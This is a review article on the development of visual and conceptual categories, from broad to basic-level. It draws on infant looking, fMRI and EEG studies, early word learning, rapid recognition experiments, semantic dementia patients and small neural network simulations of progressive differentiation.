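The 25 infants aged 19 months distinguished animate from inanimate things and humans from other animals, and their looking also fitted a model in which all eight categories were separate. The 24 infants aged 10 months showed only the animate-inanimate division. The 24 infants aged 4 months showed none of these divisions and tended to look at whichever picture was larger, more compact and less elongated.

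Spriet and colleagues suspected that these visual properties were hiding a distinction the youngest infants could make. They therefore resized the objects so that all had the same number of pixels, and tested another 24 four-month-olds. These infants did separate animate from inanimate things, even after the researchers statistically removed the effects of elongation and compactness.

Other accounts date the division differently. The CNRS press summary *What lies behind a baby's eyes* gives four months but omits the condition that the pictures were equal in size. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, put it at 10 months. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, put it between 10 and 19 months, when the narrower distinctions appeared. The experiments themselves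 support four months if the pictures are equal in size and 10 months if they are not. Even the change between those ages is uncertain, because the two groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly on animacy.

Because looking time reflects interest, two very different things that an infant finds equally interesting will count as similar. Four-month-olds strongly preferred faces, and all the faces in the experiment were animate. A model that put faces in one class and everything else in another fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), and Spriet and colleagues accept that the preference may explain part of the result. They also excluded 25 four-month-olds from the second experiment, more than they kept, although looser exclusion criteria led to the same conclusions.

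The order here is from broad to narrower, but none of the eight categories is a basic-level one such as *dog* or *chair*. The experiment therefore can't show whether infants separate dogs from cats before or after they separate animals from other things.

### Scanning two-month-olds

O'Doherty and colleagues did include basic-level categories. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany nearby neural activity. Awake infants rarely lie still in a scanner, so the researchers played nursery rhymes and made each picture grow as if it were approaching. They scanned 130 infants at about two months and invited most of them back at nine months. After removing recordings with too much movement, they had usable data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults.

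The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishware, food, towels, fences, trees, supermarket shelves and shopping carts. Each picture appeared for three seconds, and most infants saw the full set at least four times.

The researchers compared one infant's response to a picture with another infant's response to the same picture or a different one, then averaged the results over more than 14,000 pairs of recordings from the two-month-olds. Averaging removes much of the noise, but also anything peculiar to one child.

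The main results come from the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain whose activity in adults reflects what kind of thing a person is seeing. At two months, pictures from the same basic-level category already evoked more similar patterns of activity there than pictures from different categories did. The division between animate and inanimate things was also present and about equally strong. The first two rows of the table show how well the patterns fitted two broad divisions. The last two rows measure reliability by how closely the averages from two halves of each group agreed.

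| Measure | 2 months | 9 months | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventral cortex: animate or inanimate | 0.198 | 0.552 | 0.657 |
| Ventral cortex: large or small inanimate things | 0.089 | 0.299 | 0.263 |
| Ventral cortex: reliability | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.907 |
| Lateral cortex: reliability | 0.032 | 0.301 | 0.957 |

The fit with animacy nearly tripled between two and nine months. Reliability in the ventral cortex rose much less, so noisier data from the younger infants cannot explain the change. The result also held when the researchers matched the groups for head movement.

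However, the rise is a result for the group, not for individual children. Among 38 infants with enough data at both ages, an infant's pattern of similarities at two months was no closer to that infant's own pattern at nine months than to another infant's. The recordings from single infants may be too noisy for this comparison, but either way the study does not follow any one child's categories as they divide.

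### What the visual controls remove

Animals might evoke similar patterns of brain activity only because they have similar shapes. To test this, O'Doherty and colleagues calculated how much the pictures differed in size, elongation, colour and compactness, and used a partial correlation to remove the effects of these differences.

With a single control, the calculation is easy to follow. Let *r*(B,A) be the correlation between the brain's dissimilarities and the animacy model, and let C stand for differences in compactness. The partial correlation is

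[*r*(B,A) − *r*(B,C) × *r*(A,C)] / √[(1 − *r*(B,C)²)(1 − *r*(A,C)²)].

Suppose the brain data correlate at 0.3 with animacy and 0.6 with compactness, and animacy and compactness correlate at 0.5. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so compactness accounts for all of animacy's apparent effect. The animacy correlations in the table are what remained after the researchers controlled for all four features together.

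These four features are simple. Size is a count of pixels, and colour is the average of the three colour channels, which is closer to brightness than to hue. The controls do not cover texture or the curvature of outlines, which also tend to differ between animals and artefacts. With only three pictures in each category, the three cats might share an uncontrolled feature like these by chance.

In all three age groups, rubber ducks evoked patterns like those of animals. The adults knew that a rubber duck is not alive, so the grouping in this region must depend at least partly on appearance. *Animate* is a convenient label for this category, but *things that look like animals* may be more accurate.

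The choice of pictures also favoured agreement between infants and adults. The researchers began with a larger set and kept the pictures that gave the strongest and most separable responses in adult brains. This made the study less likely to reveal any ways in which infants group things differently from adults.

### The slower lateral cortex

Another region, the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, helps adults recognise objects by shape. It clearly distinguished the categories in the adult group but showed no evidence of basic-level categories or animacy in the infants. At two months, the averages from two halves of the group hardly agreed.

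Poor recordings are an unlikely cause, because the signal in this region was about as clean as in the early visual cortex, where the infants' responses were highly consistent. O'Doherty and colleagues suggest that the region has to combine sight with attention and action. Its connections also gain their insulating myelin later. Rhodri Cusack, one of the researchers, proposed in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* that the region may depend on the motor skills babies gain as they learn to reach for and grasp things.

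Alternatively, each infant might have orderly patterns in this region that differ from other infants' patterns, so the averaging would hide them. O'Doherty told The Transmitter that the team had not looked into this.

The delay still counts against one simple theory of development, in which each stage of visual processing matures before the next. The lateral region is an earlier stage of object processing than the front part of the ventral cortex, yet the ventral cortex distinguished categories first.

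### Learned or built in

The researchers also compared the infants with AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. They gave it the same 36 pictures and calculated dissimilarities from the activity of its units. A network trained on photographs matched the infants' brains better than an untrained one, even when the infants were two months old. This was true whether or not the training had used category labels. The ventral cortex was most similar to the network's later layers, which encode more complex features.

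A system can therefore acquire features like those in the infant brain from images alone, without words or any concept of an animal, but the infants may not have acquired them that way. Two-month-olds have blurred vision and little experience, and O'Doherty and colleagues think evolution may have supplied part of the structure. They tested no younger infants, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

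### Electrical recordings

Studies using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, have mostly found category signals later. EEG shows precisely when the brain responds but only roughly where.

Yan and colleagues tested 45 infants between 3 and 15 months, some of them at more than one age. The infants saw more than four pictures a second, and every fifth picture came from a target category, such as faces. If the brain responds to faces differently from the other pictures, the recording contains a rhythm at one fifth of the picture rate. Infants of 3 to 4 months showed a clear response to the pictures in general but no reliable response specific to faces. The response to faces appeared at 4 to 6 months, and responses to limbs, corridors and written characters followed at 6 to 8 months.

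Yan and colleagues' results show which categories infants distinguish first, but not which level of a taxonomy comes first, because none of the categories (faces, limbs, corridors, characters and cars) contains another. The researchers connect the early response to faces with the many faces that young infants see. A reviewer objected that maturation could equally explain a change with age, and the researchers added that alternative to the published paper.

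Xie, Hoehl and colleagues (2022), in *Visual category representations in the infant brain*, trained a program to tell from the EEG of 40 infants, aged 6 to 8 months, whether they were seeing toys, headless bodies, houses or faces. It succeeded from about 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, compared with 72 milliseconds in adults. It distinguished pairs of categories equally well whether both were animate, both were inanimate, or one was each. This suggests that the broad division had no advantage. But faces and bodies are parts of people rather than two kinds of animal, so comparing them is a poor substitute for comparing dogs with cats.

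Xie and colleagues also found that the infants' responses matched the middle layers of a trained network, whereas O'Doherty's much younger infants matched the later ones. The comparison by Xie and colleagues uses only six dissimilarities, one for each pair of the four categories. I would put more weight on the fMRI study, which used 36 pictures, although the two methods also measure different things.

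*The Development of Global-Level Categorization* (Peykarjou, Hoehl and Pauen, 2024) is the EEG study closest to the question of levels. The researchers showed 69 infants aged 4, 7 and 11 months six pictures a second, with a living thing after every four non-living ones, or the reverse. As a control, they also showed scrambled pictures, which had no recognisable shapes but kept simpler properties such as the amount of fine detail. Across the three ages, the brain's response to the change of category was stronger for the intact pictures. In an earlier experiment with a narrower contrast, animals and furniture, this difference appeared only at 11 months.

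Peykarjou and colleagues conclude that infants categorize living and non-living things from four months and that broader distinctions come before narrower ones. The evidence at four months is weak. Only six of the 24 youngest infants individually showed a significant response to the real pictures at the back of the head, and three did so for the scrambled ones. The claim about that age relies on the average across all three groups and the lack of a detectable change between them. *Animal* and *furniture* are also superordinate categories, so this broad-to-narrow order is again above the basic level.

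Several differences could explain why fMRI revealed categories at two months when Yan and colleagues, using EEG, found none at three months. The youngest group had 101 infants in the fMRI study and 17 in the EEG study. The fMRI pictures were in colour, on a plain background, and stayed in view for three seconds. The EEG pictures were grey, had patterned backgrounds and changed after less than a quarter of a second. O'Doherty and colleagues add that the late signals in EEG may come from the lateral cortex, where signals were also late in their own recordings.

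### Two levels at once

If the brain started with a broad class of animals and later divided it, there should be an age at which its responses to different animals are similar but its responses to cats are not yet distinct. This pattern did not appear at two months, at least in the ventral cortex. The broad division was no stronger than the basic-level one, and it kept growing for months afterwards. This is evidence against the strictest version of global-before-basic, in which the visual system itself contains only broad groupings until well into the first year.

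It is weaker evidence about what happened earlier, because both levels could have been present at birth, or either could have appeared first in the preceding weeks.

The basic-level result also has a weakness similar to one in Rosch and colleagues' sorting task. The model contrasts pairs of cats with pairs from any two categories, including a cat and a fence, so a brain that distinguished only animals from other things would partly fit it. The overlap is modest with 12 categories and probably does not explain the whole effect. A cleaner test would be whether brain responses to cats are more similar to one another than to responses to squirrels.

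Even a clean result would leave open whether infants can use the category. The analysis shows that the brain's responses differ in an orderly way, but not that other parts of the brain use the difference or that the infant expects anything of a cat. Nature Asia summarised the fMRI study as indicating that infants "can categorize objects at two months old". O'Doherty was more careful in The Transmitter. She said the study showed that infants can tell cats from other things, but she left open whether they know what a cat is or what it means.

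In the looking experiments, four-month-olds separated animate from inanimate things when the pictures were the same size, but their looking followed size when it varied. They could make the distinction, but it did not yet reliably guide their behavior. Two-month-olds may likewise distinguish cats from other things without reliably acting on the distinction. That would explain how a basic-level signal can exist in the brain months before infants treat a toy dog and a toy cat as different kinds of thing.

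On this reading, the order found with toys is the order in which infants come to rely on different distinctions, and the brain recordings do not contradict it. The animacy signal grows between two and nine months, which might even help produce that order, since a stronger signal should be easier to act on. But the recordings and the behaviour come from different children, so testing this idea would require scanning infants and then giving the same infants toys to sort.

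## Naming, rapid recognition and memory loss

When infants handle toys, they usually make broad distinctions first, but when they start to talk, they say *dog* before *animal*. Adults also prefer *dog* when they name pictures. But when adults see a picture for only a fraction of a second, they are better at recognizing that it shows an animal than that it shows a dog. Patients who are losing their knowledge of objects also do better with the broader category.

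### First words

Rosch and colleagues studied the early speech of one child, Sarah, whom another researcher had recorded for two hours a week. They counted her names for musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture and vehicles. Sarah used 67 different basic-level names and only one superordinate name. She also said *fish* and *bird*, but never named a particular kind of either.

Larger samples show the same pattern. *Distributional signatures of superordinate nouns* (Choe and Papafragou, 2025) cites parents' reports that only about 32 percent of children say *toy* by 18 months, although it is one of the words they hear most. For *animal*, the figures are 15 percent at 18 months and 56 percent at 24 months.

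However, a child's first words don't reliably show which categories the child has. Rescorla (1981) found that one-year-olds call squirrels, giraffes and turtles *dog*. These children may use the basic-level word to mean something close to *animal*, or they may know that a turtle is not a dog but have no better word for it.

### Why *animal* is a hard word

One explanation is that toddlers have no category of animals to attach the word to. Older children have trouble with broad classes. Golinkoff and colleagues (1995) showed children a banana and asked them to find "another one" among a grape, a monkey and a crescent moon. Three- and four-year-olds chose the grape less than a quarter of the time, seven-year-olds about half the time, and adults every time.

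But the children may have misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. Waxman and Gelman (1986) introduced three- and four-year-olds to a puppet that liked a dog, a duck, a horse and "other things like that". When the experimenter only asked the children to put together the things that belonged together, they did not extend the group to other animals. They did better when the experimenter pointed out that the three made a good group, or called them all by an unfamiliar name, *dobutsus*. These children could evidently use the broad category once they knew it was relevant.

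Choe and Papafragou therefore look to how people use the words to explain the difficulty. Calling a dog an "animal" gives less information than calling it a "dog", so speakers keep *animal* for occasions when the broader class matters. Parents rarely call a single creature an animal unless they don't know what it is. They more often use the word for a mixed group. A child who already has the category must still work out that *animal* refers to it, and seldom hears the word applied to one clear example.

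Choe and Papafragou searched about 1.3 million utterances addressed to 597 children aged one to five. They compared seven superordinate nouns with basic-level nouns of similar frequency. The phrases *kind of* and *type of* were nearly five times as likely to introduce a superordinate noun as a basic-level one. Plurals and the words *some*, *all*, *what*, *which*, *another* and *other* were also more common with superordinate nouns. Sentences that name a thing, such as *this is a cat*, were more common with basic-level nouns.

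Rarity is unlikely to explain the delay for *animal*, which occurred 2,829 times, about as often as *cat* (2,843). It may well contribute to the delay for *furniture* and *vehicle*, which occurred only 73 and 21 times.

In a second study, 120 adults read sentences in which nearly everything was blacked out except an invented word and, usually, one cue, as in *kind of zoke*. They chose between two meanings, such as *animal* and *cat*. Without a cue, they chose each about equally often. They chose the superordinate meaning about 79 percent of the time with any cue except the plural, which had a weaker effect. The cues are therefore informative enough to guide a learner. But these adults already knew both meanings, and the experiment does not show that toddlers use the cues.

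### Naming at leisure and recognising at a glance

Adults show the clearest preference for basic-level names when they name pictures freely. In the 1976 experiment, students gave the basic-level name in 1,595 of 1,618 answers and a superordinate name in one. The researchers checked whether students were just choosing the more common word. The superordinate name was more frequent in written English in nine of 15 comparisons, but students still avoided it. In the same study's matching task, students were fastest with basic-level names and slowest with subordinate names, at 659 milliseconds.

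In rapid recognition, by contrast, people respond faster to the superordinate category. When Macé and colleagues flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds, people took 434 milliseconds on average to respond when looking for birds and 394 when looking for any animal. In a separate group, the times were 452 milliseconds for dogs and 386 for animals. Both tasks used the same photographs of birds and dogs, though different people saw them in each, so the delay did not come from harder pictures.

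In the bird and dog tasks, at least 90 percent of the false alarms were responses to other animals. People looking for dogs responded to 38.5 percent of the bears, but people looking for birds responded to only 6 percent of them. Early in processing, people looking for a dog seem to have enough information to rule out a landscape but not always a bear.

In a second experiment, Macé and colleagues changed the pictures that people had to ignore.

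| Target | Pictures to ignore | Mean reaction time | Correct responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any animal | no animals | 395 ms | 94.8% |
| dog | no animals | 391 ms | 96.4% |
| dog | half of them other animals | 459 ms | 92.3% |
| dog | all of them other animals | 478 ms | 90.1% |

When there were no other animals to reject, people found dogs as quickly as they found animals. Like the sorting task Rosch and colleagues gave children, this version doesn't require the narrower distinction, because anyone who sees an animal can correctly answer "dog".

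The table also suggests that the delay for dogs may reflect how similar the alternatives were, as in the infant experiments, rather than the level of the category. People who looked for animals never had to reject anything very like an animal, such as a statue of a horse. Macé and colleagues also accept that the early "animal" signal might be only a set of typical features, such as eyes and legs.

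The advantage extends beyond animals to furniture and vehicles, the broad categories used in *The Time-Course of Ultrarapid Categorization* (Vanmarcke, Calders and Wagemans, 2016). The researchers showed 136 students pictures for 16 to 80 milliseconds, each followed by a scrambled image to interrupt further processing. Students were consistently more accurate at the superordinate level. At the shortest times, they also did better with objects on a plain background than with objects in a scene, but this difference disappeared at longer times.

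The superordinate advantage depends on knowing what to look for. Vanmarcke and colleagues report that it disappeared in earlier experiments in which the target category changed every few trials. In a long series with one target, people can prepare for the features that matter. In the 1976 matching task, by contrast, each picture came with its own name. This difference, rather than response speed, may explain some of the conflict between the two kinds of experiment.

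### What semantic dementia spares

Semantic dementia progressively destroys tissue at the front of both temporal lobes. Patients lose their knowledge of words and objects, while their perception, reasoning and everyday memory stay fairly normal until late in the disease. Warrington (1975) described how detailed knowledge disappears while broad knowledge remains.

Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed one patient, JL, for two years. At first JL could list animals and household items just within the normal range, but could name almost no breeds of dog. Listing animals requires words such as *dog* and *horse*, so JL still had many basic-level names after losing nearly all the subordinate ones.

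In more advanced cases, patients have trouble at the basic level as well. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, found that four patients with severe dementia classified pictures more accurately at the superordinate level than at the basic level, the reverse of the healthy pattern. An earlier conference poster by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, describes the same kind of test with nine patients. Each read a word, such as *kingfisher*, *bird* or *animal*, and judged without time pressure whether the next picture matched it. The two patients with the mildest impairment still did best at the basic level. The six with the most severe impairment did reliably worse with basic-level names than with general ones. As a group, the patients showed no impairment with general names.

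Narrower tests may involve less familiar things, so Rogers, Patterson and colleagues (2015), in *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, had patients sort the same photographs twice, first into animals, plants and manmade objects, then into narrower classes such as land, water and air creatures. Patients did worse on the narrower sort, especially with atypical items. On pictures whose narrower class was clear to healthy people, patients with semantic dementia sorted 91 percent of the typical items correctly but only 64 percent of the atypical ones. Healthy people scored 98 percent on the atypical items.

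Hoffman (2014), in *Broadly speaking*, found that patients' speech also shifts toward general terms that fit many contexts. These terms need not be superordinate names, so this is weaker evidence about category levels than the sorting and matching tests.

The disease roughly reverses the order in which children learn broad and narrow distinctions among objects, but it does not reverse the order in which they learn words. Children learn *dog* before *animal*, yet patients lose the ability to use *dog* correctly while they can still use *animal*, so the order of learning alone does not determine what survives best.

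### One account of both results

Rogers and Patterson explain both healthy and impaired performance with a single theory developed from neural network models. In this theory, the brain, like those models, represents similar things with similar patterns of activity, and each name covers a region of the space of patterns. The region for *canary* is small, the region for *bird* contains it, and the region for *animal* contains both.

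Damage distorts the patterns. A small distortion may move the pattern for a canary into a neighbouring bird's region, so that the patient can no longer find the word *canary* but can still say *bird*. A larger distortion may move it among the patterns for other animals, where only *animal* still applies, so patients can still use the broad name after distortions that make the more specific names unavailable.

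In normal recognition, too, the pattern takes time to form and reaches the broad region for animals before the narrower one for birds, so the name *animal* begins to become active first. *Bird* then catches up because of how people learn names. Someone who learns to call a canary a bird can apply this to robins and sparrows, which have similar patterns and the same name. Learning the name *canary* also carries over to robins, where it is wrong. Learning that a canary is an animal carries over correctly to fish and dogs, but only weakly, because their patterns are so different. *Bird* therefore develops the strongest link to the patterns it covers.

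Either level can come first, depending on when a person answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activity of *animal* starts to rise at time 10 and grows by 0.02 per step, while that of *bird* starts at time 15 and grows by 0.04 per step. A person who answers only when a name's activity reaches 0.6 will say *bird*, because it reaches that level at time 30 and *animal* does so at time 40. But at time 18, *animal* is at 0.16 and *bird* is at 0.12, so a person who must answer then will do better with *animal*.

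This led to the prediction that healthy people would also reverse their preference if they had to hurry. In the version on the poster, people read a word, then heard four evenly spaced beeps and had to answer exactly on the last one. The picture appeared at varying times before that beep. When people had as long as they normally took for basic-level names (about a second), they did best at the basic level. As the researchers shortened the time, first by 250 milliseconds and then by 400, the basic-level advantage over general names disappeared and then reversed.

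This reversal is the best evidence for the account. The older theory holds that objects activate basic-level categories first, and broader categories through them, which gives no reason to expect a reversal. The patients are also evidence against the older theory, because they can recognise something as an animal without identifying its basic-level category, which the theory says happens first.

But the reversal doesn't prove that the brain works like the network. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, derive the same three results, the ordinary advantage and both reversals, from a model with no network in it. Their model favors categories that give the shortest description of how similar things are. For example, two cats and two trucks form six pairs, which allow 15 comparisons of how similar one pair is with how similar another is. The rule that members of the same category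 are more alike than members of different ones settles eight of those comparisons at once. Both accounts could be right, with Close and Pothos's model describing which categories are useful and the network describing how the brain finds them.

Some other patients' results are harder to explain. In *Contrasting patterns of comprehension for superordinate, basic-level, and subordinate names*, Crutch and Warrington (2008) asked patients to match spoken words to pictures. Three patients with semantic dementia did better with names such as *bird* and *fish* than with *goose* and *shark*. Four stroke patients showed the opposite pattern and also understood *Dalmatian* better than *dog*. In *Naming a giraffe but not an animal*, Forde and Humphreys describe another patient who could produce basic-level names but not superordinate ones.

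These cases show that broad names are not easier for everyone with brain damage, and that distortion of the patterns is not a complete explanation. The 2015 study by Rogers, Patterson and colleagues attributes its stroke patients' difficulties to damage in the systems that select the right knowledge for a task. But those patients, like those with semantic dementia, sorted pictures better into broad classes than into narrow ones. A stroke may therefore make a broad name harder to use while leaving the broad distinction fairly intact, though the two studies tested different patients.

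### New names and invented categories

If similarity determines which names people learn easily, the basic-level advantage should appear even for names they have never heard before. Lake's *Categories and Concepts* reproduces an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which adults learned new words such as *fep* from pictures. After one example, they applied the word to most things in the same basic-level category but to relatively few others in the same superordinate category. When they saw three different animals, for instance, they extended it to all the animals. People evidently assume that a new name has a basic-level meaning until the examples suggest otherwise. But these adults already knew the words *dog* and *animal*, and may have treated *fep* as a translation of one of them.

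Experiments with invented objects avoid this problem, because familiar words and parents' naming habits can't explain their results. In 1982, Murphy and Smith taught adults the names of invented tools at three levels, controlling how often people met each name and when they learned it. People still classified the tools fastest at the middle level. In the same year, Mervis and Crisafi asked children aged two and a half to five and a half to sort invented objects. The children mastered the basic level first, then the superordinate and finally the subordinate.

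Other experiments with invented objects show that the advantage depends on how all the visible features fit together. People can show it for categories whose members share no parts. It can also disappear when size, colour or texture conflicts with the grouping based on parts.

Expertise seems to move the favoured level in a similar way, by making narrower classes more distinct. The birdwatchers Tanaka and Taylor tested gave subordinate names to 74 percent of the birds they saw, but the dog experts did so for only 40 percent of the dogs, perhaps because most specialised in one or two breeds. D'Lauro (2008) cites a similar finding that people identify a familiar face as a particular person, such as Tom Cruise, as quickly as they identify it as human.

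These results support the claim that names are easiest to learn for classes whose members are alike and differ clearly from members of similar classes. However, the researchers who invented the objects also decided which level would have this property, so the results can't show that *dog* and *chair* have it in the real world. The results also don't rule out an early category of animals in infants. Members of an invented superordinate category typically have little in common that a child can see, and they never move or eat. An infant can notice that real animals do both long before learning a word for it.

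## Simulations in small neural networks

Infants' behaviour does not reveal whether their narrower categories come from dividing broad ones. Researchers can check whether a neural network's categories form this way by reading the activity of every unit during training, and psychologists have done so with small networks. These networks usually form broad groups and then split them, for reasons that are fairly well understood. It is less clear how closely their training resembles an infant's experience.

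### The Rumelhart network

The psychologist David Rumelhart introduced the best-known of these networks in 1990. An earlier theory had represented knowledge as an explicit hierarchy, with *canary* linked to *bird* and *bird* to *animal*, and Rumelhart wanted to show that a network could learn the same facts without such a hierarchy. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) adapted his network to study how children's knowledge develops.

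The network has an input unit for each of eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and each of four relations (*is a*, *is*, *can* and *has*). The output units stand for properties, including names. When the researchers switch on *canary* and *can*, the correct outputs are *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing*. The relation represents the situation in which a child meets the item, so *can* corresponds to watching a canary and *is a* to hearing someone name it.

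Each item unit feeds a layer of eight representation units. A second hidden layer combines their activity with the relation and feeds the outputs. Every item has its own input unit, so the network starts with no information about which items are alike. The input for *pine* is no closer to *oak* than to *salmon*, so the network can learn that pines resemble oaks only from the properties they share.

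The network received every item-relation pair once per training epoch. Rogers and McClelland paused the training at several points, switched on each item in turn and measured the distances between the patterns in the representation layer. After 50 epochs, all eight patterns were nearly the same. After 100, the animals had separated from the plants, but the oak was still closer to the rose than to the pine. By 150 epochs, the birds had separated from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and individual species separated last.

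This is progressive differentiation in the full sense. The four animals move away from the plants as a group, and the group then divides.

### Why broad distinctions come first

Rogers and McClelland attribute the superordinate-first order to coherent covariation, the tendency of sets of properties to occur together across many items. In the network's training data, everything that moves also has skin, lacks roots and is called an *animal*.

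Suppose the four animals still share one pattern, which produces an output of 0.5 for both *move* and *fly*. The table shows the correct output minus the actual output for each animal.

| Property | robin | canary | salmon | sunfish | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *can move* | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| *can fly* | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Training on any of the four animals changes the weights leading to *move* in the same direction, so the changes add up. For *fly*, training on the fish undoes the changes made by training on the birds. The network can't learn which animals fly until birds and fish have different patterns.

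The patterns depend on the weights from the items to the representation layer, which training changes only to the extent that a change would reduce errors at the output. Once the weights leading to *move* have begun to work, moving the animals' patterns away from the plants' reduces the error, so *move* strongly influences the patterns. *Fly* has little influence because the weights leading to it cannot yet use a difference between birds and fish. As the network learns *move*, that error disappears, while the weak but consistent errors from *fly*, *wings* and *gills* accumulate and gradually separate the patterns for birds and fish.

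How often a property occurs matters much less. Three of the eight items are yellow (the canary, the daisy and the sunfish) and only two have wings, but the network learned that canaries have wings well before it learned that they are yellow. The items with wings also share feathers, flying and the name *bird*, while being yellow doesn't reliably occur with any other property.

Covariance measures this for pairs of properties. It is the proportion of items that have both properties, minus the product of the proportions that have each one. For *skin* and *move*, it is 4/8 − (4/8 × 4/8) = 0.25. For *wings* and *fly*, it is 2/8 − (2/8 × 2/8) = 0.19, and for *wings* and *yellow* only 1/8 − (2/8 × 3/8) = 0.03. *Grow* is true of all eight items, so its covariance with every property is zero. The network learns *grow* first, but this property doesn't distinguish the items from each other.

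Pairs are only part of the explanation, because two properties that go together have little effect if they are unrelated to any others. So Rogers and McClelland looked for the larger patterns that account for most of the covariance. The strongest separates plants from animals, the second birds from fish, and the third trees from flowers. Later patterns distinguish single species. The network learned these distinctions in nearly the same order, and an exact solution for a simpler network explains why.

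On this account, the network does not learn a category early just because it is high in a taxonomy. Rogers and McClelland point out that the network would be slow to separate toys from tools, because neither class has a consistent set of properties. It should learn a superordinate category early only if the members share many properties that other things lack. Infants distinguish furniture from animals by 9 months, even though adults could list no attributes common to furniture, possibly because animals are such a coherent group that anything else stands out from them.

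### Networks trained on infants' pictures

The properties in the Rumelhart network are facts that adults know about plants and animals. Quinn and Johnson (1996), in *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development*, instead measured photographs used in experiments with three- and four-month-olds. They used 24 pictures, three each of cats, dogs, elephants, rabbits, chairs, tables, beds and dressers, and kept one more of each for testing.

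The network had 13 inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs. Eight inputs gave measurements of the head and face, such as the distance between the eyes. The other five gave the number and length of the legs, the length of the tail, and the height and width of the whole object. If an object lacked a feature, the input for that feature was zero. The outputs were the eight basic-level names plus *mammal* and *furniture*. The researchers counted a category as learned when its output rose above 0.5 and the outputs for wrong categories stayed below 0.5.

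Nine of the 13 inputs describe a head, face or tail, which furniture doesn't have, so the broad distinction might have been easy only because of these inputs. Quinn and Johnson therefore trained a second network with just four inputs: the number of legs, their length, and the object's height and width. A third network had all 13 inputs but no outputs for *mammal* and *furniture*. The table shows how many single-picture presentations had taken place by the time each category appeared.

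| Category | 13 inputs | Four inputs | 13 inputs, no broad names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mammals and furniture | 120 | 7,200 | 480 (hidden units) |
| elephants | 960 | 21,600 | 960 |
| dressers | 3,600 | 7,200 | 3,600 |
| rabbits | 3,600 | 14,400 | 3,600 |
| dogs | 3,600 | not learned | 3,600 |
| cats | 3,600 | not learned | 10,800 |
| tables | 3,600 | 14,400 | 10,800 |
| beds | 3,600 | 43,200 | 7,200 |
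| chairs | 7,200 | 28,800 | 3,600 |

The broad distinction came first in all three networks. The second network had also formed a category for dressers by 7,200 presentations, but it had earlier responded to them only as furniture. The third network is the most informative because it formed the broad grouping as a by-product of learning the narrow names, without being trained on the categories "mammal" or "furniture". After 480 presentations, one of its hidden units had an average activity of 0.08 to 0.21 for the four mammals and 0.80 to 0.83 for the four kinds of furniture.

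The second network never learned to tell cats from dogs. Infants have similar trouble. After seeing cats with their heads covered, they look equally long at the bodies of new cats and dogs.

A fourth network shows that a broad name alone does not make a category easy to learn. Quinn and Johnson replaced *mammal* and *furniture* with two arbitrary classes, one containing cats, elephants, chairs and beds, and the other the rest. The network learned these classes at about the same time as the basic-level ones. Its hidden units had already separated mammals from furniture, but this no longer helped it learn the broad names.

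The simulations led Quinn and Johnson to predict that infants form global categories before basic-level ones some time before three months. Their later looking experiment with two-month-olds supports this prediction. The brain recordings neither confirm nor refute it, because both levels were already present at that age.

There is also some doubt about which ages such models apply to. Mermillod et al. (2013) examined related networks designed to imitate how three- and four-month-olds learn about cats and dogs. They argue that the networks are a better model of older infants.

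### Naming and damage

The Rumelhart network forms a broad group of animals early, whereas children say *dog* before *animal*. To reproduce both results in one network, Rogers and McClelland enlarged it to 21 items and gave it separate relations for general, basic-level and specific names. They also counted the names that two mothers used when speaking to their children. The mothers used the most common basic-level names more often than the general ones, and used only three of 40 specific names for plants and animals. Rogers and McClelland therefore presented each basic-level name three times as often as any other name in training.

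The researchers counted the most specific name with activity above 0.7 as the network's answer. After 2,000 epochs, it called all the trees *tree* and all the birds *bird*, and by 8,000 epochs it gave every specific name. Its representations nevertheless developed from broad to narrow. After 400 epochs, they separated plants from animals but did not yet clearly separate narrower groups. Children may likewise learn their first words in a different order from the categories those words name.

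Much of this advantage for basic-level names came from their frequency. When Rogers and McClelland presented every name equally often, the advantage was slight and became negligible after about 2,000 epochs. It also varied by item: the network learned *bird* before *sparrow* for the sparrow, but *penguin* before *bird* for the penguin, which shares fewer properties with other birds. Frequency cannot explain why the adults in Murphy and Smith's study were fastest at the middle level with invented tools, so this simulation may understate how much the structure of categories helps people.

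To imitate semantic dementia, Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights between the items and the representation layer. General names were the most robust to this damage, whether they had been rare or common in training. Properties other than names followed the same pattern. At a moderate level of noise in the original network, the canary's output was 0.63 for *move*, 0.47 for *wings* and 0.43 for *sing*. As in Rogers and Patterson's explanation for patients, general names and properties are more robust because they cover a larger region of the space of patterns.

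### A network with no levels

Activity in the Rumelhart network passes once from input to output, so the network has no reaction times. Rogers and McClelland treated stronger activity as a sign of a faster answer. *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network* (O'Connor, Cree and McRae, 2009) used an attractor network, in which activity changes over time as units send it back and forth until the whole pattern settles into a stable state.

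Their network had 30 units for the forms of words and 2,349 for features of things, such as *has a pit* or *used for pounding nails*. All the feature units were connected to one another, and no layer or unit represented a level of a taxonomy. The features came from lists of what people knew about 541 basic-level concepts, with 30 people describing each concept. The researchers left features that stated a category, such as *a vegetable*, out of the network and used them only to decide which things belonged to each of 20 superordinate categories.

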